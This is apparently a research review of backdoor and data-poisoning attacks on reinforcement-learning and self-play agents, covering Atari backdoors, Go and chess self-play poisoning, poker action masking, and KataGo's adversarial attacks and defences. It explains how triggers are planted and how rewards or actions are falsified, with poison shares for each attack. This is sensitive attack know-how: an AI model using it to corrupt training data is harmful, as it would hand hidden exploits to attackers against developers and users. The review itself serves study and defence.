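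These runs would not have stopped a poisoned network from taking over, because SAI promoted each new network without a test match.

If the trigger comes up in self-play, the program gets a chance to correct itself. In Shen and Xia's trials, the program refused the planted move 75–80% of the time when the move lost stones. In self-play, the search behind each refusal would have supplied a policy target against the move, and the games in which the program did play it would have tended to end in real losses, so a planted move of that kind might not survive many rounds. Zhou and Riis argue more generally that wrong labels are usually harmless in AlphaZero-type training because repeated self-play gradually replaces them with better ones, and that they may even help by making the program explore more.

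If the trigger does not come up in self-play, the program has no games from which to learn the right reply. Wang and colleagues expect training to remove exploits that are easy to discover, since the program will tend to run into them while playing itself. A trigger made of particular stones played in a particular order may be hard to discover, so the backdoor could last until changes elsewhere in the network happened to erase it.

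The search can also keep a misjudged position out of the training data. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives the example of a chess position that the network wrongly scores as good for White. Ordinary search does not visit it, so self-play never produces the games that would correct the mistake. The paper proposes a modified search that targets badly misjudged positions so that the next round of training can fix them. This might also expose some backdoors, but only those whose trigger the search can reach, and the paper did not test it against poisoning.

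Evidence from small games suggests that self-play does not reliably correct mistakes, even without an attacker. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compared the moves of trained AlphaZero programs with those of a perfect solver. In Connect Four, the programs from three training runs played 60 complete games, and every game contained at least one mistake, usually within the first few moves. They chose a best move 79% of the time in these games but only 59% of the time in 56 randomly generated positions. The opening position occurs in every self-play game that starts normally, so the early mistakes cannot be due to the position being rare in training. In Chomp, where players take turns removing squares from a grid, the programs found every winning reply in sample games on square boards, but on slightly oblong boards they made mistakes starting with the first move. Whether self-play corrects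 an error seems to depend heavily on the game, and it might or might not correct a planted move in Go.

### Later attempts

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Shen and Xia's experiment, and no study that poisons a complete AlphaZero- or MuZero-type training loop and compares it with a matched clean run. The closest work is by Braun and by Zhou and Riis. In Braun's chess run, cut-off games corrupted a complete loop, but by accident, and he had no otherwise identical run without the fault. Zhou and Riis controlled the share of wrong labels but only simulated self-play.

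*BACKDOORL* (2021) comes closest to a deliberate attack of this kind. It planted a backdoor in agents that compete one against one, with an opponent's behaviour as the trigger. The agents learned the backdoor by imitating prepared examples, not by generating their own games in an AlphaZero loop. Further training weakened the backdoor but did not completely remove it, so a backdoor in a Go program could plausibly survive some self-play. However, further training with a fixed goal is a milder test than many generations of search and new games.

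Computing costs no longer rule out the missing experiment, at least for chess. Renting the machine for Braun's final training run, which produced 3.25 million games, cost $43.20. At that price, five clean and five poisoned runs would cost about $430, not counting development and the test matches. Five runs per group could be enough to detect a backdoor that works in most poisoned runs and in none of the clean ones, but they are too few to detect a small loss of strength. Saving the network after each round would show whether the backdoor fades once corrupted games are no longer added.

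## Controlled experiments with video-game agents and competing agents

Researchers have tested deliberate poisoning far more often on single agents than on self-play. In the usual experiment, a neural network learns a video game while an attacker changes a small part of its observations and rewards. The game does not adapt to the agent, and the agent chooses actions directly from the network's output, without tree search. Such experiments can show how much corrupted data it takes for a network to learn a hidden behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence on whether that behaviour would survive self-play.

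### A backdoor from 0.025% of the training data

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that learned six Atari games, including Breakout, Pong and Seaquest. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch to the agent's observation and set the reward for that step to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did not. The attacker needed to alter only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The trained agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was on the screen.

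Kiourti and colleagues compared a strong attacker, who could change the agent's observations, rewards and actions during training, with a weak one, who could change only observations and rewards. The strong attacker forced the target action in half of the poisoned states, while the weak one had to wait for the agent to try it. The two attacks worked about equally well in Breakout. With the patch constantly on the screen, the agents lost a life after an average of 24 states under the strong attack and 26 under the weak one. A clean agent lasted 723 states with the same patch, so the patch alone did no harm. Without the patch, the poisoned agents lasted 660 and 621 states and the clean agent 613, a small difference given how widely individual trials varied. The researchers do not report how many agents they trained for each result, so it is unclear how much the attack's success varies between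 training runs.

The patch never appears in ordinary play, so every training example that contains it is corrupted (a local share of 100%), whatever the overall poison share is. This helps explain why a low poison share was enough. The number of corrupted examples, 20,000, is probably more informative than the poison share. Smaller patches required more corrupted examples, and so did an untargeted version of the attack, which trained the agent to act at random when it saw the patch.

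The poisoned share also looks smaller when counted in states rather than games. One poisoned state in 4,000 is 0.025% of states, but a Breakout game has five lives. If each life lasts about 600 states, a game has about 3,000, and roughly three games in four would contain a poisoned state late in training. In a board game, an attacker might get only one useful trigger position from each corrupted game. Getting 20,000 such positions would then take 20,000 games, or 0.1% of the 21 million in AlphaZero's Go run. This calculation only converts states to games, and a Go network might need many more poisoned examples than an Atari agent, or many fewer.

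### Changing only what the agent sees

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker who changed only the images the agent saw during training and had no control over rewards or actions. A person would hardly notice the changes. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could move by at most 1 in some experiments and at most 8 in others.

The method uses the gradient of the training loss, which determines how each training step changes the network's parameters. The attacker calculates a second gradient, for a loss that is small when the agent takes the target action, and adjusts the images until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

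$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

where $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss and $g_{\text{adv}}$ the gradient of the attacker's loss. It is 0 when the gradients have the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Ordinary training on the altered images then also teaches the target behaviour.

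In one experiment, the trigger was a faint pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. The researchers trained four Breakout agents for each of the four possible target actions, with 5% of the training data poisoned. When the pattern appeared, the agents gave the target action an average probability of 97–99.5%. The researchers report only minor losses in ordinary play.

Another experiment tried to make agents take a target action on one screen of Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 possible actions. Clean agents usually fired up and to the right there, and chose "left" or "down" at most 0.1% of the time. With 25% of the data poisoned and the larger colour changes, the probability of the target action rose to 66–93%, depending on the action. The average score in ordinary play fell from 1,696 for clean agents to between 842 and 948 for three of the four target actions. For the fourth,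 which was close to what clean agents already did, it rose to 2,139. Each figure is an average over ten agents.

The attacker also has to know the agent's current parameters, because the gradients depend on them. When Foley and colleagues calculated the changes for one Breakout agent and applied them to the training of another, the attack failed for all four target actions, even with 100% of the data poisoned. So the share of poisoned data can be a poor guide to an attack's difficulty unless we also know what the attacker knows. These agents also learned from recent experience and discarded old data, so the attacker had to keep calculating new changes throughout training.

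### SleeperNets and the limits on rewards

Fixed rewards of +1 and −1, as in TrojDRL, do not always work, because the later consequences of an action can outweigh them. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proposed an attack that cancels those consequences. In a state with the trigger, the recorded reward becomes

$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the target action, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The learner judges an action by its reward plus $\gamma V(s')$. The two value terms cancel, which leaves 1 for the target action and 0 for every other, whatever happens next. The attack also adjusts the reward for the step before, so that the change does not distort ordinary play. To estimate $V(s')$, the attacker waits until an episode is over and adds up the rewards that followed.

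The researchers tested SleeperNets on six tasks, including two Atari games, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading. The attack could poison between 0.005% and 0.5% of the training steps, depending on the task. It succeeded 100% of the time in all six, and the poisoned agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return on average. Under the same limits, the weak version of TrojDRL succeeded at least 98% of the time in the Atari games but only 57% of the time in a highway-merging task. In that task, SleeperNets had a success rate above 95% when it could poison 0.25% of the steps. TrojDRL exceeded 90% only with a limit of 2.5%, and the agent's ordinary return was then 11% lower.

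Each figure comes from three training runs at the attack's best setting. SleeperNets had an advantage because it had six settings to choose from in each task, while the other attacks had two. With three successes in three runs, the true success probability could still be as low as 44% at 95% confidence. Across all six tasks, the attack succeeded in 18 of 18 runs, which raises that lower limit to about 82% if the attack is equally reliable in every task.

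The attacker can also stop poisoning while the backdoor works and resume when its success rate falls below 100%. With this method, the poison share in Breakout was about 0.001%, a thirtieth of the budget. This suggests the backdoor lasted through much further training without new corrupted data, probably because ordinary play never contained the trigger and so gave the network no examples that would correct it. However, the attacker has to keep measuring the agent's behaviour during training.

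SleeperNets sometimes needs rewards far outside the normal range. In Qbert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two older attacks produced rewards from about −5 to +6. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, and a range check would expose the attack. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* illustrates why clipping matters with a case in which the target action ends the game, while another action earns 1 on every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the other action is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$, but an attacker who must keep rewards between 0 and 1 can offer at most 1 for the target action.

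The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, gets around this by falsifying the recorded action. It finds steps where the agent made a good choice, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then associates the target action with the good outcome that followed. With rewards limited to the normal range and 0.3% of steps poisoned, Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time in Qbert, Frogger and Pacman, averaged over five runs. SleeperNets succeeded 56%, 0% and 11% of the time, respectively.

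Poisoning more steps did not always make an attack more successful. In Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time with 0.1% of steps poisoned but failed completely with 0.3%. Q-Incept improved with the larger budget wherever its success rate could still rise. In a network-defence task, for example, its success rate rose from 31% to 93% when the poisoned share increased from 0.5% to 1%. In highway merging, however, it reached only 62% even with 10% of steps poisoned.

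The researchers explain most of these differences by how much harm a single wrong action does. A Breakout player can often stand still safely for several steps, while merging into the wrong lane causes a crash and ends the episode. Shen and Xia's Go backdoor also worked less often when the planted move lost stones.

Q-Incept is a closer model for board games than SleeperNets, because a game result in AlphaZero is always between −1 and +1. An attacker could rewrite the search probabilities of a won game to favour the planted move, and the stored example would still be consistent. Replaying the whole game might reveal that the program had played a different move.

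### Attacks through the simulator

Later work has given the attacker less access. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, studied a developer who publishes a simulator with a hidden flaw. The developer can neither see nor change the rewards, which the victim's own software calculates. If the trigger appears and the agent does not take the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never appeared. Random actions usually lead to poor results, so the agent learns to take the target action even though no reward is falsified.

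The researchers call the attack Daze and report that it performs at least as well as older attacks in Atari games and simulated robotics. They also proved that it works for any task in which acting at random is never optimal. Its stated poison rate counts only the states with the trigger. If the random phase continues with probability 0.75 after each step, it lasts four steps on average, so each time the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the attack adds about four uncounted altered steps. The number of uncounted steps falls as the agent learns to take that action.

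Rathbun and colleagues transferred the backdoor from simulation to a wheeled robot, which drove into another robot when it saw the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also demonstrated a backdoor on a real robot, using printed patterns as triggers. Its attacker concentrates the poison on states where the choice of action matters most, as a 2023 attack called BadRL did. The robot's reaction to a printed pattern is good evidence that such backdoors can still work after the move from simulation to hardware, but the robot does not generate its own opponents as a self-play agent does.

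### Poison shares side by side

All figures in this table are in single training steps or observations. An attack succeeds if the agent favours the target action when the trigger is present. "Gradient alignment" is Foley and colleagues' attack.

| Attack and task | What the attacker changes | Poison share (steps) | Attack success | Ordinary performance | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, six Atari games | Observations and rewards; in one version also actions | 0.025% | 99–100% | Close to clean | Not stated |
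| Gradient alignment, Breakout with pattern | Observations | 5% | 97–99.5% | Minor loss | 4 per target action |
| Gradient alignment, one Seaquest screen | Observations | 25% | 66–93% | 50–126% of clean score | 10 per target action |
| SleeperNets, Breakout and Qbert | Observations and rewards | Up to 0.03% | 100% | 100% of clean return | 3 per task |
| SleeperNets, highway merging | Observations and rewards | Up to 0.5% | 100% | 99% of clean return | 3 |
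| Q-Incept, Qbert | Observations, actions, and rewards within the normal range | 0.1% | 100% | Little loss reported | 5 |
| Q-Incept, highway merging | Observations, actions, and rewards within the normal range | 10% | 62% | Little loss reported | 5 |

The shares in the table range from 0.025% to 25%, mostly because the attackers control different things and the target actions harm the agent to different degrees. A lower share therefore does not necessarily mean a better attack. For example, the SleeperNets attacker can set any reward, while the gradient-alignment attacker cannot change rewards.

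The researchers also chose most of these shares in advance, so the shares are not the minimum an attack needs. The SleeperNets budgets come closest to a minimum, because Rathbun, Amato and Oprea set them near the point below which all three attacks became much less successful. *Angel or Demon* capped the share at 0.4% in nine tasks, but let every attack tamper with actions because the target action otherwise occurred too rarely in training. A count of poisoned steps can therefore overstate how many examples teach the backdoor.

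The table leaves out several other published poisoning shares because they come from experiments in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *CS-GBA* (2026) poisoned 5% of such a data set, half the share in *BAFFLE* (2022), and measured success by how far the agent's total reward fell when the trigger appeared rather than by how often the agent took a target action.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studied an agent that learned to drive by copying recorded actions. The attacker added a small red patch to some of the images in which the driver had pressed the accelerator and left the recorded actions alone. When 5% of the acceleration images (2.31% of the whole data set) had the patch, the agent accelerated nearly every time it saw the patch, on average over five runs. Ordinary driving hardly changed until the attacker had marked 70–80% of the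 acceleration images. This experiment is closer to Shen and Xia's than to self-play, since the agent never generates its own data.

### An opponent's moves as the trigger

A backdoor in a board game such as Go needs a trigger that the rules allow, because a player can't add pixels to an opponent's view of the board. *BACKDOORL* tested such triggers in four two-player competitive environments. An opponent triggered the backdoor with a sequence of legal actions, and the victim's win rate fell by 17–37% compared with games in which the backdoor was inactive.

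Rathbun, Amato and Oprea point out that planting a backdoor by imitation, as this attack does, requires full control of the training procedure. The attacker prepares all the training rather than adding a few false games to someone else's, so the share of poisoned games would mean little here. The attack study is therefore good evidence that legal moves can trigger a backdoor in a competing agent, but not that a small share of corrupted games could plant one.

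Measuring the backdoor's effect on win rate also requires a comparison with an agent that has no backdoor, since that agent might also play worse against an opponent that behaves strangely. But an opponent that spends time on the trigger may weaken its own play, and the measured fall in win rate would then understate the backdoor's effect.

Later research on multi-agent systems includes MARNet (2022), which attacks cooperating agents, and PolicyCleanse (2023), which detects and weakens backdoors in competing agents. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) cites both. Cooperating agents are a less useful model for chess or Go because teammates don't gain by exploiting each other's planted mistakes.

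### Removing actions during self-play

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) is closer to self-play than the single-agent studies because both players learn during the attack. An adversary removes some of one player's legal actions, such as raising in poker, and this player, called the victim, does not know that they are missing. The attack changes the game but leaves the records genuine, so it is an attack on the environment rather than a falsification of games.

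Training has two levels. At the lower level, the victim learns to win as much as possible with the actions it has left. At the upper level, the adversary learns which actions to remove so that the victim wins as little as possible:

$$\pi_M^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi, M\Big], \qquad M^* = \arg\min_M V_0(\pi_M^*)$$

where

- $M$ is the mask, which determines the actions that remain available in each situation;
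- $r_t$ is the victim's reward at step $t$;
- $\pi_M^*$ is the policy that the victim learns under the mask;
- $V_0$ is the victim's average winnings.

In practice, Kujur alternates between the levels. The players train for 500 hands, the adversary adjusts its mask once, and the cycle repeats 20 to 25 times.

The games are small versions of poker. Kujur measures their size in information states, each of which is everything that a player knows when it has to act: its own card, any card on the table and the betting so far. Kuhn poker has three cards, two actions and six information states for the victim. Leduc poker has six cards, three actions and about 50 information states. Kujur extended Leduc to decks of 10, 20 and 40 cards, the largest of which has 5,531. The victim in these experiments was a neural network, and each figure is an average over five runs:

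| Cards in the deck | Information states | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the victim lost 3.00 per hand under the learned mask, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.15. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 0.09 when it had all of them, so the choice of which actions to remove matters. In a separate Leduc experiment with a simpler learner, Kujur made the random mask affect exactly as many information states as the learned one. The loss was still larger under the learned mask, at 2.32 compared with 1.03. The learned mask also did more damage than a random one when the adversary could not see the victim's private card.

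Kujur also reports that the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the game, from 2.2 to 4.8 times the loss under random removal. These ratios include the small loss that occurs without any attack. Subtracting it gives ratios of 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, in order of game size, so the advantage rises sharply between the two smallest games and shows no clear trend afterwards. Four games are too few to establish how the attack would behave in full-scale poker.

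The intervention is also large. In the simpler Leduc experiment, the learned mask affected about 66% of the victim's decisions. Kujur's closest test of a small intervention is in Kuhn poker, where the mask removed an action in one of six information states. The victim lost 0.21 per hand when the adversary learned which state to target, and 0.02 when the state was random or no action was removed. When the mask covered four of the six states, random removal did more harm than learned removal. Targeting seems to help most when the adversary can affect only a few decisions, which fits the idea that concentrated corruption can have a larger effect than its overall share suggests.

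### Whether self-play made the damage worse

Kujur states that self-play amplifies the attack, citing a comparison in Kuhn poker. The victim scored −0.975 ± 0.09 against an opponent that kept learning and −0.841 ± 0.36 against a fixed one. The first range (−1.065 to −0.885) lies within the second (−1.201 to −0.481).

If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, as in most of the paper's results, the difference is −0.134 with an interval from about −0.51 to +0.24, so self-play might have made the attack much more damaging or somewhat milder. If they are standard deviations, detecting a true difference of this size would take about 60 runs of each kind, but Kujur's smaller experiments used five to ten. This comparison therefore does not establish the claim, though it may well be right.

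Kuhn poker is also a poor game for testing amplification. Each decision has only two options, so removing one leaves a forced move. Kujur reports a score of −0.98 when all six information states are masked and the victim has no choices left. The self-play score of −0.975 is so close to this that the victim probably had few or no real decisions. Any amplification would then come from an opponent learning to exploit a player with little or no choice of moves, rather than from feedback between generations as in an AlphaZero-type program.

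A further problem affects all the poker results. The mask stayed in place during evaluation, so a low score combines two effects: the victim may have learned a worse policy, and it also has fewer actions to play with. An experiment in Leduc poker separates them in part:

| | Tested with all actions | Tested with actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with all actions | +0.05 | −0.58 |
| Trained with actions removed | Not reported | −2.65 |

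The immediate handicap from the mask lowered a normally trained victim's payoff by 0.63 per hand, and training under the mask was associated with a further loss of about 2.07. This further loss must come from an opponent that learned to exploit the missing actions, from poor learning by the victim, or from both. If the opponent had stayed the same, a victim that learned well under the mask could not have ended up worse than before, since it could keep its old policy wherever the mask allowed. The second figure therefore does not by itself show damage to the learned policy.

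The missing test would train the victim under the mask, restore all its actions and then play it against clean copies. Any remaining loss would be evidence of a changed policy. Training the victim normally after that would also show how fast the damage fades, which is $k$ in the feedback model. Kujur's finding that victims do not recover comes from longer training under the mask, so it does not show how fast the damage would fade without it.

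### What simulation can isolate

Small experiments let researchers set the poison share exactly and change one part of an attack at a time. To find out why Q-Incept works, its developers removed only the falsified actions and kept the altered observations and rewards. The attack's success rate in the network-defence task fell from 93% to below 5%. A live self-play project could hardly make this comparison, because no one can rerun years of volunteers' games with one detail changed.

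In a simulation, researchers can also stop the opponent from learning, which is useful because a poisoned program in self-play changes its opponent as well as itself. Kujur's fixed-opponent runs are a sensible way to separate the two effects, although they need more repetitions and a game with more choices. Such experiments take little computing time. The one with the largest poker game took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer.

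The agents in these experiments do not look ahead with tree search, which might correct a planted error in an AlphaZero-type program. TrojDRL's agents took the target action 99–100% of the time, while Shen and Xia's Go program, which did search, played the planted move in 50–60% of trials. The two studies differ in many other ways, so search may explain only part of the gap. Still, the success rate against an Atari agent is probably too high an estimate for a program that searches.

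A single agent also keeps getting uncorrupted feedback from a game that does not change, whereas a poisoned self-play program may stop reaching the positions that would correct its errors. The poker experiments include opponents that adapt, but their largest game has 5,531 information states, and Kujur leaves games with more than 100,000 to future work. Even those games would be far smaller than Go, where nearly every game soon reaches a position the program has never seen.

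## What live volunteer-run Go and chess projects show

Volunteer-run projects train full-scale Go and chess programs, with tree search, on millions of self-play games. Each project happens only once, so there is no clean run to compare it with. The best available substitute is to compare networks from before and after a change. In December 2022, KataGo's author, Wu, altered the starting position of fewer than one self-play game in a thousand, a change well suited to this comparison.

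### The cyclic attack

Wu was responding to the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained, which beats KataGo with the cyclic attack. In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties one by one. An amateur in KataGo's place would capture the small group inside. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and that confidence often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

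Wu suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of a ring. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. In a group that branches like a tree, the network can add up the liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a ring, that total can return to its starting point, so the network may count the same liberties again and overestimate the ring's safety. Editing the position to break the ring removes the error, even if the inner group stays surrounded, which supports this explanation.

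The type of network can't be the whole cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant points on the board exchange information directly. An adversary using a cyclic attack still won 78% of games against the program when the program used 65,536 visits per move. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore the positions that would expose the error.

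### What 0.08% of the games taught KataGo

Wu picked positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding variations, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. KataGo then played both sides as usual, so the moves and results were genuine. Wu was unsure whether such a small share would have any effect. He later added other rings that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo already started some games from chosen positions, including difficult openings that rarely come up in ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues put the overall share of such games at 14%.

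The original adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a June 2022 network that used 4,096 visits per move, but none of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. Those two networks differ in size. The last network before the change is a fairer comparison because it had the same design as the May 2023 network. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won all 50 games against that earlier network at 200 visits, but none of 50 against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. The adversary still won 5.9% of 2,000 games when the May 2023 network used a single visit.

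This improvement probably came from a modest number of games. The project added about 266 million training positions between the two networks of the same design, or roughly 5.4 million games at the run's average of 49 positions per game. A share of 0.08% would be about 4,300 of those games, and 0.3% would be about 16,000.

This is the effect of the local share, meaning the proportion of games with large, vulnerable rings that came from the chosen positions. Wu estimated that such rings occurred naturally in at most 0.1% of games. At that upper limit, the local share would be 44% if games from the chosen positions made up 0.08% of training games, and 75% if they made up 0.3%. The natural frequency is probably lower, so the real local shares were probably higher.

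### How far the lesson carried

KataGo learned to beat this particular adversary but not to handle rings in general. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the newer networks, and it then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The revised adversary won only 56% of its games against the 2022 network, which the original had beaten 97% of the time, so it had apparently specialised in the weaknesses that remained.

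Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024. One of their adversaries exploited a weakness that did not depend on rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo's play relies on taking one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that should have been dead survives. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training.

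In the table, every adversary uses 600 visits per move, and the visits listed are KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Visits | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,600 | Original cyclic | 0% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic, retrained in 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift attack | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic, retrained on late-2023 networks | 65% |
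| December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic, retrained on late-2023 networks | 27% |
| May 2024 | 512 | Gift attack | 0% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic, retrained on late-2023 networks | 3% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 56% |

The February 2024 additions almost eliminated the two attacks they came from, but a new cyclic attack beat the resulting network more often than not, even at 65,536 visits. Developing it from the 2023 adversary took 293 more days of training on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the estimated 41,511 days that went into the May 2024 network. The main new feature of the attack was a bigger, more elongated ring.

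A person can use some of these attacks too. *Positional adversarial training*, the web page that accompanies the experiments, includes a game in which Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, after two failed attempts. The differences between rings matter little to a human player, but KataGo's network seems to learn to handle them partly separately.

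An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the network to learn a narrow response without changing the rest of its play, and KataGo's networks seem to learn that way from small amounts of data. For the same reason, if developers discover a backdoor, adding corrective games may remove the version they know about but leave close variants working.

### A defence that used 18% of the games

Tseng and colleagues also tried a much larger share of adversarial games. Starting with the June 2022 network, they had KataGo play 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When KataGo's win rate levelled off, they trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and they repeated the cycle nine times.

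In a preliminary experiment unusually close to a dose-response test, the researchers trained the 2022 network on ten mixtures of recorded self-play games and games against the adversary. When at least 20% of the training data came from games against the adversary, the network often became much weaker in ordinary play. At 5% or less, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. The researchers chose to take 10% of the data from games against the adversary. This corresponds to 18% of the games, because the network trains on both sides' moves in self-play but only on its own moves against the adversary.

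The experiment used a fixed set of recorded games, so it did not include the feedback of self-play. It still gives a rough idea of how many unusual but honest games it takes to weaken a strong Go network overall. That amount was far larger than the few tenths of a percent from which KataGo learned about rings, although KataGo trained on rings for much longer.

In the nine-round experiment, each new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary at 256 visits. Games against the adversary must have made up far less than 10% of the replay window at first, because the window held about 68 million positions and started out full of older KataGo games. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 16 million training steps. With about one new position for every four steps, the window would by then have contained about 4 million new positions. About 400,000 of these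 would have come from games against the adversary, which is 10% of the new positions but only about 0.6% of the whole window.

The final network remained exploitable. The last cyclic adversary beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without exposing them to the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Training against the adversaries therefore helped more against some new attacks than others, particularly when KataGo searched longer.

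The defended network also lost to the 2022 network it came from in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The adversary games may have caused some of this deficit, but the researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal self-play to simplify the experiment. Comparing the defended network with one trained under the same simplified conditions on self-play alone would have separated the two causes.

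### Whether the chosen positions caused the change

KataGo's live run has the same problem because its networks also grew stronger through ordinary training and changed in design between 2022 and 2024, and no parallel run left out the ring positions. A network that learned to beat the original adversary might have done so without those positions.

The timing makes general improvement an unlikely explanation, because each of two separate additions to the training data was followed by a drop in the win rate of the attack it targeted. The original adversary's win rate fell against networks of different designs, at about the same rate relative to the amount of data they had trained on. A year later, the cyclic adversary trained on late-2023 networks could beat every KataGo network of the same design until Wu added positions from its games, and then its win rate dropped.

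Wang and colleagues found further evidence inside the network. They compared nine networks saved at roughly equal intervals of training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. They gave each network a position with a ring and measured how its internal signals differed from those of the June 2022 network, one of the nine. The last two networks differed much more than the other six, so ordinary training over a similar period did not produce the same change. In one layer, the largest differences were in two or three of 256 channels (sets of signals that cover the whole board). The same channels also changed when the researchers broke the ring, which links the change to rings specifically, although the comparison covers only a few positions.

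It is harder to say how much the chosen positions contributed, because Wu's positions were well selected and their share changed over time. The drop also came faster after the 2024 additions than after the 2022 ones, perhaps because the network had already begun to learn about rings.

The case still did not test a malicious attack. KataGo learned something true about Go from the ring positions, and its search and the results of later games would confirm it, whereas both would contradict a false lesson. But a planted pattern can be easier to learn because it can be identical in every corrupted game, while KataGo had to recognise rings of many shapes. The case therefore does not show that 0.08% of forged games could plant a backdoor in KataGo, or that Shen and Xia's 3.2% was 40 times more than necessary.

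### The rating drop at Leela Chess Zero

In the spring of 2018, the volunteer-run chess program Leela Chess Zero began to lose strength. Its rating had become unstable from network 253 onwards, and the developers looked for the cause over the following weeks. *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (Leela Chess Zero, 2018) records their findings and shows how difficult it can be to tell corrupted data from other faults.

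The developers first found that the network received different inputs during play than during training. The network receives a position as a stack of 8×8 grids, called planes, most of which show where particular pieces stand. One plane holds the count for the 50-move rule, which limits how long a game can continue without a capture or a pawn move. Another plane is all ones. The training program filled in both planes, but the program that played the games left them empty. The network therefore chose its moves from incomplete inputs, and the resulting games became its next training data.

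Version 0.10 of the playing program corrected the mismatch. The rating rose for one round of training, then began to fall again. The developers reduced the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the network. That helped for a few rounds, but then the rating fell again. They then multiplied the value part of the loss by 0.25, so that game results had less influence on training. The rating rose and stayed up through the next four rounds.

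Meanwhile, the developers had calculated how often the program reused its data. Volunteers produced about 160,000 games a day with 135 positions each, or 21.6 million positions. The project trained about six networks a day, with 50,000 steps of 1,024 positions for each network:

$$\frac{6 \times 50{,}000 \times 1{,}024}{160{,}000 \times 135} = \frac{307{,}200{,}000}{21{,}600{,}000} \approx 14.2$$

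Each position was therefore used about 14 times on average, although the developers thought it should be used at most once. This repetition encourages overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold in new games. The value estimates are especially vulnerable because a single game's result would enter training about 1,900 times, with 135 positions used 14.2 times each.

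The project's developers concluded that overfitting had contributed more to the rating decline than the software faults had. The empty planes had been in the program since version 0.5, and correcting them around network 271 did not stop the decline. The rating began to rise as soon as the developers reduced the weight of the value loss, around network 287.

This is plausible, but the successive changes make it hard to tell the causes apart. At six networks a day, the two corrections were less than three days apart, and volunteers would have played only about 430,000 games in that time. If the replay window held more games than that, some games from the faulty program were still being used for training when the rating recovered. The later recovery may therefore be partly due to the earlier correction. The developers had also changed one search setting in version 0.8 and removed another from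 training games. They also found that the program did not properly separate its test data from its training data.

Poisoning with false results could have looked much the same. The rating would have fallen and the value estimates would have become unreliable. Reducing the weight of the value loss would have helped, because it reduces the influence of all results, true or false. Developers might then have blamed overfitting and left the false games in the data. Conversely, if a new group of volunteers had joined just before network 253, developers could easily have wrongly suspected them of poisoning the data.

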